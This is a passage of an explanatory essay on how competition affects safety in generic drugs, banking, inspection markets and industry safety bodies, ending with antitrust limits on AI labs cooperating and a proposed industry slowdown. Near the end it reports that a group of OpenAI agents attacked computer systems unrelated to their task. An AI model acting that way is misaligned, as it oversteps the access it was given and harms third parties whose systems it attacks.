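A new drug starts as a monopoly. Its maker runs long, expensive clinical trials to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and no other firm may sell the drug until the patents expire. Before 1984, a firm that wanted to sell a copy after that had to run extensive trials of its own. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets the firm show instead that its copy, called a generic, is bioequivalent, meaning that it matches the original in ingredient, form, strength and performance. Rivals can then enter cheaply, and prices fall sharply. According to Ishitani's *In Defense of the Middleman* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, generics cost 80 to 85 percent less than brand-name drugs and make up 91 percent of American prescriptions.

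The rules specify what a generic drug maker must produce but let its managers decide much of how to make it. For example, a firm must train its staff but decides how thoroughly. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, points out that two firms can make equivalently designed drugs, one with skilled staff and premium materials and the other with poorly trained staff and out-of-calibration equipment. Quality can also decline after approval. Ishitani cites an FDA review that found some generic production lines had run day and night since the 1960s with few upgrades.

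Patients can hardly detect any of this. Pharmacies don't usually tell them who made a generic before they buy it, and the FDA's public inspection reports name the factory but not the drugs. Insurers generally pay a pharmacy the same amount whichever version it stocks, so the pharmacy earns most by stocking the cheapest. Four buying groups purchase over 90 percent of the generics that pharmacies sell, according to Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026), and they use that power to push prices down. Califf, a former head of the FDA, writes in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483, Part 3* that older generics often sell for less than it costs to make, check and distribute them safely. Such a maker has little profit to lose, and patients are unlikely to notice if it skimps on quality, so concern for its reputation gives it almost no reason to keep standards up.

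### More serious recalls, fewer minor ones

Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, tested whether competition is associated with lower manufacturing quality, using 939 recalls at 64 firms from 2002 to 2014. They measured competition with the FDA's Orange Book, an annual list of approved drugs that shows whether each product was approved through the full process or the shorter generic one. Competition increases as more generic versions enter. The Orange Book has no sales figures, so a measure built from it, unlike an HHI, can't distinguish a market that ten makers share equally from one where one of the ten sells nearly everything.

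The FDA classifies recalls by the harm a defect could cause. Class I defects could kill or permanently injure someone, Class II defects could cause medically reversible harm, and Class III defects are minor problems such as small labelling mistakes. *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018) reports that more competition was associated with more Class I and II recalls but fewer Class III recalls.

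Ball and colleagues suggest that this pattern reflects managers' discretion over minor recalls. A firm that finds a dangerous defect has little choice but to recall the drug, but its managers can decide whether a labelling mistake is worth the expense of a recall. If competition makes managers announce a smaller share of minor defects, Class III recalls can fall while quality gets worse, just as an airline that reports fewer of its incidents can look safer. This explanation is more plausible than the literal reading, in which competition makes firms worse at keeping drugs pure but better at labelling them.

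Recall data alone can't prove this, since they leave out unannounced defects. But managers do use discretion over recalls. Claims Journal's *Forgoing Recalls, Med Device Firms Sometimes Use Doctors to Screen for Defects* (2018) describes an experiment in which Ball and two co-authors asked managers at medical device companies to make recall decisions. The managers were less likely to recall a product if a doctor could spot the defect before using it. The experiment didn't vary competition, so it supports only part of the explanation.

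The increase in serious recalls is harder to explain as a reporting effect. If firms under pressure also hide some dangerous defects, the true increase is larger than the recorded one. A stronger objection is that popular drugs attract more makers and also come in more batches, any of which can be defective. In Ishitani's data, drugs that were later recalled were in markets with an average of 12.4 competing products, compared with 10.7 for drugs that were never recalled. The recalled drugs had a lower median price, at 41 cents per unit compared with 76, but they also sold almost four times as much.

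### Counts that makers don't control

The FDA sends warning letters after finding serious violations, so they don't depend on a firm's willingness to report itself. *Do Firms Skimp on Quality in Competitive Markets?* (2019), a conference paper co-written by David Ridley of Duke University, presents a model in which a firm with low margins is more willing to risk a penalty that would force it out of the market. In industry data from 1999 to 2017, generic makers had more warning letters than brand-name makers, as the model predicts. The paper doesn't seem to have reached a journal, and Ridley's list of publications, which runs to 2026, doesn't include it.

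However, brand-name and generic makers differ in more than the number of rivals they face. A brand-name production line may make one product for years, while a generic line may switch among 20 to 30 products in a year, and each switch risks contaminating one drug with another. The number of warning letters also depends on the regulator. The FDA sent drug makers 19 in the 2015 financial year and 94 in 2018, but in a statement quoted by FDA Law Blog, it attributed the rise to better targeting of risky factories rather than to worse drugs. If inspectors visit generic factories more often because they consider them riskier, those extra inspections explain part of the gap between generic and brand-name makers.

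The 2019 paper also found that warning letters jumped when the FDA began to monitor foreign factories more closely, which implies that many violations had gone unnoticed. Ball describes a more recent example from India, where the FDA used to warn factories weeks or months before an inspection, then tried arriving unannounced. At the same factories, the odds of the worst inspection grade were nearly 250 percent higher when inspectors came without warning. If 10 percent of announced visits had ended with that grade, about 28 percent of unannounced ones would have. Some of this difference could be because the FDA chose to surprise factories it already suspected.

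Patients and doctors can report harm without the maker's cooperation. A 2025 study by Noh, Ball and others compared Indian-made and American-made generics with the same active ingredient, form and method of delivery. Among mature generics, the Indian versions had 54 percent more reports of serious harm after adjustment for sales, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events*.

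Ball attributes the result to cost-cutting, because the problem was worst among older drugs, which have the lowest margins. This fits the idea that price competition lowers quality, but the study compared countries, not markets with different numbers of drug makers. Weaker inspection abroad could explain much of the gap. Patients' health could also explain much of it if the people who take the cheapest versions are sicker.

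### What large buyers punish

Patients may not see a drug's quality, but the companies that buy drugs in bulk see some of it. Ishitani linked drugs to the factories that made them and to FDA inspections and recalls from 2000 to 2022. About 57 percent of factories failed at least one inspection, and 28 percent received the worst grade. Makers recalled 12 percent of drugs for a Class I or II defect. Some drugs were more prone to recalls than others, since a drug with one recall was 3.3 times as likely as the average drug to have another in later years.

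Ishitani used difference-in-differences to compare recalled drugs with drugs whose first recall came later. Purchases of a drug fell by 60 percent after a recall and stayed low for up to ten years, long after the maker had usually fixed the problem. Failed inspections had little effect on purchases.

The most likely reason is that a recall leaves pharmacies without the drug, while a failed inspection usually doesn't. The buying groups lose money when a drug runs out, but a slightly impure pill costs them nothing unless someone finds out. Ishitani estimates that the groups treat a bid from the maker of a recalled drug as if its price were 13 percent higher. In simulations, this preference raises the share of drugs without a recall by 27 percent, so buyers improve quality even though they mainly care about supply.

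Losing 60 percent of sales is a severe penalty, though it deters makers with thin margins less. It also gives makers a reason to keep quiet about defects, which makes Ball and colleagues' explanation of the missing Class III recalls more believable. Ishitani studied only the two more serious classes, and buyers may react less to a minor recall. But a manager who has seen a rival lose most of its sales may be unwilling to risk even a minor one.

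### When one factory supplies half the market

So far the evidence points towards less price competition. But many generic markets already have very few makers. Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2017), in *The Landscape of US Generic Prescription Drug Markets, 2004-2016*, counted the manufacturers of each drug in each form, such as tablets or injections. The median market had about two, and about 40 percent of markets had only one. The share with one or two rose over the period, as more makers left and fewer entered. (Ishitani's averages are higher partly because a market with twelve products counts twelve times.)

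Production of injectable drugs is especially concentrated because sterile factories are expensive to build. According to Brookings, single factories have supplied 60 percent of the one-litre saline bags, half of the injectable morphine and half of the carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, sold in the United States.

Concentration makes disruptions rarer but larger. The table compares two markets in which each factory has an independent 5 percent chance of closing in a given year.

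| | Ten equal factories | Two equal factories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one closes | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Supply lost if one closes | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Extra output needed from each of the others | 11 percent | 100 percent |
| Average share of supply lost | 5 percent | 5 percent |

The average loss is the same, but patients in the first market may never notice a closure, because the other factories can probably make up the difference. In the second market, the remaining factory would have to double its output. Ishitani found that in markets with few makers, a recall raised the probability of a national shortage by 41 percent, because competitors didn't replace all the lost supply.

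Cancer patients faced such a shortage in 2023. FDA inspectors reported a "cascade of failure" in quality control at Intas Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company where employees had poured acid on quality records. The FDA banned drugs from two Intas factories that supplied large shares of several medicines, including the chemotherapy drug cisplatin. Hospitals across the country rationed chemotherapy, and the shortage delayed treatment for up to 8 percent of cancer patients in 2023 and 2024. Intas wasn't unusually bad by Ishitani's measures, since about 40 percent of makers had recalls or failed inspections at least as often. Its failures became a national emergency because it held such a large share of the market.

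A large market share can also weaken the regulator. If closing a factory would leave hospitals without an essential drug, the FDA has reason to overlook violations that it would punish at a smaller factory. Brookings calls this "too important to fail" and warns that it undermines deterrence. A dominant maker may therefore fear inspections less than one with many rivals.

Concentration also doesn't reliably give drug makers the margins that are supposed to pay for better quality. Berndt and colleagues found higher prices where there were fewer manufacturers, but were surprised that prices hadn't risen more. Hospitals buy through large groups, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, limits price increases, so an injectable drug can have one dominant factory and still sell for less than a dollar. Patients then bear the risk of relying on a single factory whose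 owner earns too little to maintain spare capacity.

### Attempts to make quality visible

By 2026, three American programmes were trying to give hospitals and pharmacies better information about drug makers. The FDA was assessing how well factories manage quality, the Healthcare Industry Resilience Collaborative was rating suppliers' reliability, and US Pharmacopeia, which sets drug standards, was testing products and measuring how well supply could withstand disruption. Brookings reports that all three were in early or pilot phases, so nobody yet knows whether they change what buyers choose.

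Ball wants to go further and have every label show a quality rating of one to five stars and the country of manufacture. In an experiment with thousands of consumers and pharmacists, people preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. Brookings objects that patients can usually only accept the version the pharmacy has in stock or go without. The experiment shows that people would use the information if they had a choice, but that isn't enough to make pharmacies offer them a choice.

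Ishitani expects more disclosure to have little effect on large buyers, because they already follow recalls closely, and thinks paying them to choose reliable makers is more promising. In a simulation of one such policy, the share of drugs without a recall rose by 24 percent and prices rose by 29 percent. But the least reliable makers lost so much that they would probably leave the market.

Stricter regulation can also reduce the number of suppliers. *Do Firms Skimp on Quality in Competitive Markets?* found that fewer firms entered when monitoring increased. *Quality Regulation and Competition* found that when Chile began to require proof of bioequivalence for generics, the number of products fell by 25 percent and the average price rose by 10 percent. The damage was mostly in small markets, which have the fewest suppliers.

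A US Senate Finance Committee proposal from May 2024 is meant to reward reliability without leaving hospitals dependent on one manufacturer. Medicare would pay hospitals extra if they signed contracts of at least three years for injectable generics with reliable supply chains, committed to buying substantial amounts, and had an agreement with a second manufacturer in case the first failed.

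## Do banks and inspectors take more risks when they face more rivals?

Governments may hesitate to let a large bank fail, just as the FDA may hesitate to close a factory that makes half the country's morphine. A bank's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it. Banks borrow from one another, so one that can't repay may bring down others, and worried depositors may withdraw their money from healthy banks too. The bank's owners have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. Collapses on this scale are so rare that a bank can take large risks for years and still look sound.

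Several of the best-designed studies find that competition makes banks riskier, but others find the opposite, and the effect depends heavily on regulation. Inspectors paid by the customers they inspect have a different problem, because those customers can avoid a strict inspector by hiring a rival.

### The profit a bank stands to lose

A bank needs a charter, or licence, to operate. Its charter value is the future profit it would lose by failing, and this is higher when the bank has few rivals.

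In the earlier example of limited liability, the owners of an indebted firm had a stake worth 5, and a gamble with a 50 percent chance of bankrupting the firm raised the average value of that stake to 12.5. Suppose the firm is a bank with a charter value of V, which the owners keep only if the bank survives. They will turn down the gamble if

5 + V > 12.5 + V/2

which means V must be above 15. A bank with a charter value of 20 plays safe. If new rivals cut that value to 10, it gambles.

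Ordinary lenders would charge a reckless bank more interest, but insured depositors have no reason to, because the insurer repays them if the bank fails. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) examines why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its fifty years, then ran into major problems in the early 1980s. Banks paid a fixed rate for the insurance however risky they were, so they could always have profited from taking more risk. Keeley argued that competition had eroded their charter values, the future profits they would lose by failing. Banks then chose riskier assets and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

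The data in a working paper version, Keeley (1988), cover 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Banks that investors valued highly relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. But investors may value a bank highly because it is well run, so this pattern alone doesn't show that charter value made banks careful.

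### Expensive loans and risky borrowers

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and argued that market power can make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals charges higher interest on loans, which can lead borrowers to choose riskier projects.

Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. One always returns 112. The other has a 40 percent chance of returning 120 and otherwise returns nothing. If the loan carries 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business a profit of 7 and the risky one an average of 6, so it chooses the safe one. At 10 percent, the safe project leaves only 2 and the risky one an average of 4. The business now chooses the risky project, and the bank has a 60 percent chance of losing its money.

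But cheaper loans don't always make a bank safer. *Bank competition and stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2013) describes later models in which a bank that earns less on each loan also has less to lose if the borrower defaults, so it may finance riskier projects. Competition can also give a bank less reason to investigate its borrowers, since a rival may win the good ones once they have proved themselves.

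*Credit Market Competition and Liquidity Crises*, a theoretical paper by Elena Carletti and Agnese Leonello in the Review of Finance, gives another reason why competition might prevent crises. When competition lowers what loans earn, a bank gives up less profit by holding cash, so it keeps more on hand to repay depositors.

### Why the safest market might be in the middle

In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together. In reality, some borrowers repay even in a bad year, and their interest helps cover losses on the other loans. When Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) added this to the model, competition reduced the number of defaults but also reduced the interest income that covers the losses from them.

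The table uses invented numbers. Each bank has lent 100, of which 4 is its owners' money, and loses half of any loan that defaults. For simplicity, depositors earn no interest.

| | Crowded market | A few banks | Near-monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest per 100 lent | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Loans that default in a normal year | 3 percent | 3.5 percent | 8 percent |
| Defaults that would wipe out the bank | 11.5 percent | 16.4 percent | 23.3 percent |
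| Rise in defaults the bank can survive | 3.8 times | 4.7 times | 2.9 times |

If a recession multiplies defaults by four, only the bank in the middle column survives. The bank in the crowded market earns too little to cover its losses, and the near-monopolist has too many bad borrowers. The risk of failure is therefore U-shaped, first falling and then rising as more banks enter the market. In the model, the safest number of banks varies from market to market, because it depends on how borrowers react to interest rates and how closely their defaults are linked.

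### Comparing banks in 79 countries

Beck and colleagues measured how the relationship between market power and risk differs between countries, using data from 1994 to 2009. Their measure of market power is the Lerner index:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

A bank that charges 10 for a service that costs 9 to provide has an index of 0.1. They measured safety with the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital/assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

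If a bank earns an average of 1 percent on its assets, holds capital equal to 8 percent of its assets, and has returns with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, its Z-score is 30. This means its returns would have to fall 30 standard deviations below their average to use up its capital.

The study compared banks within the same country and year, which removes the effects of national recessions and of laws that apply to every bank. In a country with average regulation, a bank whose Lerner index was 0.13 lower (one standard deviation) had a Z-score about 18 percent lower the next year. In a country with generous deposit insurance and strict limits on banks' activities outside lending, the predicted gap was 37 percent. Generous insurance makes gambling with depositors' money easier, and banks that can't enter other businesses have fewer ways to replace lost profit.

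The results give limited support to the U-shaped curve. Safety rose with the Lerner index up to about 0.28 and then fell, but the decline was statistically significant only above 0.33, where the study had 5 percent of its observations. Most banks were in the range where a higher margin went with more safety.

Profit raises both the Lerner index and the Z-score, so the two could rise together even if market power had no effect on risk. When Beck and colleagues measured risk by the volatility of profits alone, the average relationship was much weaker. In almost half the countries, it was reversed or statistically indistinguishable from zero.

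The study also measures margins rather than the number of rivals. Once it accounted for margins, banks with a larger market share were not significantly safer. A merger that made a bank bigger without raising its margin would therefore probably not make it safer. Beck argues in the World Bank's *Bank Competition and Stability* that regulation and supervision affect banks' fragility more than competition does.

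### Letting banks cross state borders

For most of the twentieth century, US states kept out banks from other states. They began to open their borders in 1982, each on its own schedule and often to only a few states at a time. California, for example, admitted banks from Arizona, Texas and four other states in 1987 and from Nevada in 1989. A national law ended the remaining barriers in 1995.

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used these changes to measure competition separately for each bank. Banks tend to expand into nearby places, so when California opened to banks from Arizona, a bank in southern California faced more new competition than one in northern California. Comparing banks within one state and year rules out explanations such as a recession that hit the whole state.

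The 2017 working paper by Jiang, Levine and Lin covers 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. When a bank moved from low competition (the 25th percentile) to high competition (the 75th), the volatility of its share price rose by about 50 percent. Its average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days rose by a similar amount. Profits and charter values fell, as Keeley's theory predicts. Banks also lent more to new customers and earned more from business other than lending.

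Share prices react quickly and are harder for a bank to manipulate than its accounts, but a volatile share price is only a precursor of failure. The result also depends on measuring competition bank by bank. When Jiang and colleagues instead used statewide concentration or the year a state first let in banks from other states, they found no significant effect on risk.

Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), an earlier study of the same reforms, reached the more favourable conclusion that bad loans declined after states deregulated. Besides adding competitors, the reforms also let banks spread their lending over several regions and made badly run banks easier to take over. Either change could have made banking safer even if competition itself made it more dangerous.

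Akins, Li and colleagues, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, raise another problem with studies of deregulation. New, untested banks and disruption at established ones may cause instability for a while, even if more competition makes the market safer in the long run. They compared US states during the 2007–09 financial crisis and found that banks facing less competition were more likely to fail. The study measured actual failures under severe stress, but states with less competition could also have differed in other ways that made the crisis worse.

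### Towns with 6,000 people

Nineteenth-century American banks provide a cleaner test. The country had no central bank or deposit insurance, and banks couldn't expect a rescue. Most national banks had only one office, so each town was close to a separate market. But a simple comparison of towns could mislead. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that an attractive market can draw in new banks and increase lending at the same time.

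The law provided a way around this problem. Anyone who founded a national bank in a town with more than 6,000 people had to raise twice as much capital as in a smaller town. When a new census put a town over that line, the higher requirement applied only to new banks. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) compares existing banks in towns just above and just below the line after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that a town with 6,100 people is otherwise much like one with 5,900.

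Over the next decade, towns above the line gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks on average, a large difference when most towns had only one or two. Existing banks there increased their lending by 12 to 15 percentage points less and were about 8 percentage points less likely to fail.

Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reproduced the failure estimates, which ranged from 7 to 9 points. The lending result was less robust and mostly lost statistical significance when they dropped the highest and lowest 1 percent of values.

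The estimated effect on failures is surprisingly large, given that only 4 percent of all the banks failed in a decade. For it to be correct, banks just below the line must have failed much more often than average, and those just above it almost never. One of the main estimates uses 1,125 observations near the line, which would include about 45 failures at the average rate. That is enough to detect a large difference and its direction, but not to measure its size precisely.

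In a draft, Carlson and colleagues found the same difference in lending in towns where no new bank opened during the decade, so the threat of a new rival was apparently enough to make banks lend more. Safer banking also reduced farm output. Ten years later, counties with towns above the line produced $15 to $18 less per person, compared with an average of about $60.

### Banks that expect a rescue

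A very large bank may expect the government to rescue it because its failure would damage the whole economy. Its lenders then have less reason to worry about its risks, and its owners may have less to lose.

In the charter value example, a bank with a charter worth 20 turned down the gamble because playing safe was worth 25 to its owners and gambling only 22.5. Suppose the owners now expect a 50 percent chance that, if the gamble fails, the government will save the bank and let them keep the charter. Gambling becomes worth 27.5, so they take it. A merger that raises a bank's charter value can still make it more reckless if the bank becomes too big to close. A rescue that protects depositors but leaves the owners with nothing doesn't encourage the owners to gamble, although lenders who expect to be repaid will still be less careful.

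After the US government rescued the bank Continental Illinois in 1984, a senior regulator told Congress that the largest banks would not be allowed to fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990) found that the share prices of those banks rose in response, while those of other banks fell. Investors evidently valued the implied promise of a rescue, but the price changes don't show that the banks then took more risk.

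Small banks can also expect a rescue if enough of them fail together. Beck and colleagues explain that a regulator who would close one failing bank may save many that fail at once, which gives banks a reason to make the same kinds of loans as their rivals. Splitting a giant bank into ten smaller ones may therefore not help much if all ten hold the same risky mortgages.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether very large banks, including those with assets worth more than a quarter of their country's GDP, respond differently to competition than other banks. They found no significant difference. But they tested only how these banks' risk changes with their margins, so large banks could still take more risk than others at every level of competition.

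### When customers want a lenient inspector

In the model of hospitals with fixed fees, rivals make a hospital work harder at whatever attracts patients. Patients want to survive, so this effort can save lives. The same pressure can make a garage that tests car emissions less strict, because a driver with an old car wants it to pass and most of the harm from its exhaust falls on other people.

Suppose a regular customer brings a garage $215 a year from tests and repairs, and the expected penalty for passing a car that pollutes too much is $50. If the nearest rival is far away, failing the car might carry a 10 percent chance of losing the customer, an expected loss of $21.50. That is less than the penalty, so the garage fails the car. If a rival next door raises the chance to 60 percent, the expected loss is $129, and the garage has reason to pass the car.

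*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State to compare pass rates at facilities with different numbers of nearby rivals. Facilities with more rivals passed a considerably larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted the price of a test, so facilities had less scope to compete on price.

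The best evidence that competition itself encourages leniency is that a garage that fails a car loses more customers when there are other garages nearby. Cleaner cars in busy areas could explain part of the difference in pass rates, but they don't so easily explain this larger loss of customers.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared the two older agencies' ratings across industries and over time, as Fitch's market share varied. Where Fitch had gained more of the market, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked less closely the interest rates that investors demanded, and predicted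 default less well.

This evidence is weaker than that from the emissions study, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose borrowers differed in ways the data didn't capture. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) accounted for lasting differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Rating agencies also have more reason than garages to protect their reputation for accuracy, because a borrower gains little from a rating that investors don't trust, while a driver needs only a valid certificate.

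Having few inspectors doesn't guarantee strictness either. Before the 2008 crisis, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave their top rating to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, even though the ratings industry was still highly concentrated. A bank that sold these securities could bring an agency a lot of repeat business, so losing even one such bank would have been expensive.

Who chooses and pays the inspector may matter most, and the same question arises for outside evaluators of AI models. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully,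 and the plants they audited reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and it didn't vary the number of auditors competing for work.

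## Can rival firms cooperate on safety without merging?

One argument for having fewer firms is that they can agree on safety standards more easily. Economists reason the same way about price-fixing. Suppose n firms agree to keep prices high and split the industry's profit equally. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If δ is again the value today of a dollar received one period from now, a firm keeps the agreement if

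(1/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.98 for fifty, so an agreement among fifty firms should rarely last. An agreement to spend more on safety, or to launch products later, is just as fragile if a firm that breaks it can take its rivals' customers.

Yet two American industries built lasting safety bodies before their main waves of mergers.

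### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. More than fifty utilities had nuclear plants or were building them, and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that they joined because the public and the government judged the whole industry by its worst plant, so a second accident anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country.

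About every two years, INPO sends about 20 people to each plant for around two weeks. Some work for INPO and others are on loan from other operators. They watch the staff at work and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of all the member companies at a yearly meeting, so an executive with a badly rated plant has to face colleagues who know the rating. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with better ratings. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit problems, but people who live near a badly rated plant don't find out about the rating.

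Peer pressure alone wasn't always enough. INPO complained to the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a harsh letter about its management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO has influence partly because the NRC can step in when a company ignores INPO.

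US reactors had about seven automatic shutdowns each per year in 1980, compared with 0.73 in 1999–2009. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but nobody can tell how much, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent the near-disaster at Davis-Besse. But INPO survived the arrival of competition, and shutdowns kept falling after the plant sales.

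### Airlines that share their flight data

In 1997 a presidential commission called for an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. The FAA, airlines, aircraft makers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal. The team studies past accidents, estimates how many deaths each possible remedy would prevent, and picks the most promising remedies, which its members adopt voluntarily.

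Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight-recorder data and crew reports. A non-profit contractor, MITRE, removes the names and looks for dangerous patterns that no airline could see in its own flights. The FAA has agreed not to punish most of the mistakes that crews report. Without that promise crews might report much less, as they did with near-collisions in the early 1970s.

According to the FAA, the team's work, together with new aircraft, new rules and other activities, cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Accident rates were already falling by about 7 percent a year in Rose's data, and at that pace risk would have dropped by 52 percent in ten years. An 83 percent fall leaves risk about 65 percent below that trend. But one more disaster would have changed the result considerably, and the period ended just before the Colgan Air crash.

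The effects of cooperation are also hard to separate from those of regulation. One of the team's first priorities was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and in 2000 the FAA made it compulsory. Mergers can't explain much of the improvement, because most of the large ones came after 2008.

Sharing data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years. The records existed before the crash, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

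### Why these two worked and Responsible Care mostly didn't

Nuclear operators and airlines both suffer when a competitor has an accident, because frightened customers and politicians seldom blame only one company. Both industries also have regulators that can close a plant or ground an aircraft if cooperation fails.

Airlines and nuclear plant operators win few sales through safety. Electricity customers can't choose the safer reactor, and airlines avoid advertising their safety records because that reminds passengers of crashes. A company therefore loses little by teaching its rivals what it has learned about safety. A company that breaks a safety agreement saves some money but doesn't take its rivals' customers, so it has much less temptation to cheat than a member of a price cartel does.

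Chemical companies shared a reputation but lacked effective enforcement. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical makers responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member of their trade association had to accept. For more than a decade, the association didn't require outside checks and had no real penalty for members that fell short.

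*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical firms, allowing for each plant's size and what it made. Members polluted more than non-members at the start and improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's toxic air pollution by 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Because dirty firms might have joined to improve their image, the researchers used features of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. This method works only if those features don't affect the plant's pollution in some other way.

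In a separate paper, the same two economists found that Responsible Care cut accidents by 69 percent. The effect is surprisingly large, but the contrast makes sense because an explosion destroys a firm's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from air pollution falls on the neighbours. A voluntary programme may help firms avoid accidents they already want to avoid, but do little to reduce harm to outsiders.

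### What US competition law allows

AI companies have begun to cooperate too. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit described in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Rivals could also test one another's models, share reports of near misses, pool computing power for safety research, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

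The legal risk comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that joint testing and research would usually fall under the rule of reason. A joint pause is much riskier, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, which the act was meant to stop.

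A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry couldn't overrule that decision.

A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers only agreements. But fear of a lawsuit can prevent even an agreement that is probably legal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests this may have been because sharing unreleased models would have drawn more scrutiny. Companies also can no longer look for reassurance to the US government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which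 were withdrawn in December 2024.

Felstead sets out several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. An amendment could allow pauses with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, if they are transparent, temporary and open to review.
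- A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Congress could extend it to dangers from AI models.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines without waiting for Congress.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they act.

### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei wants other companies to act as if the incident had been their own, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

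The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match that commitment.

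Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case built almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They also use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

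### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

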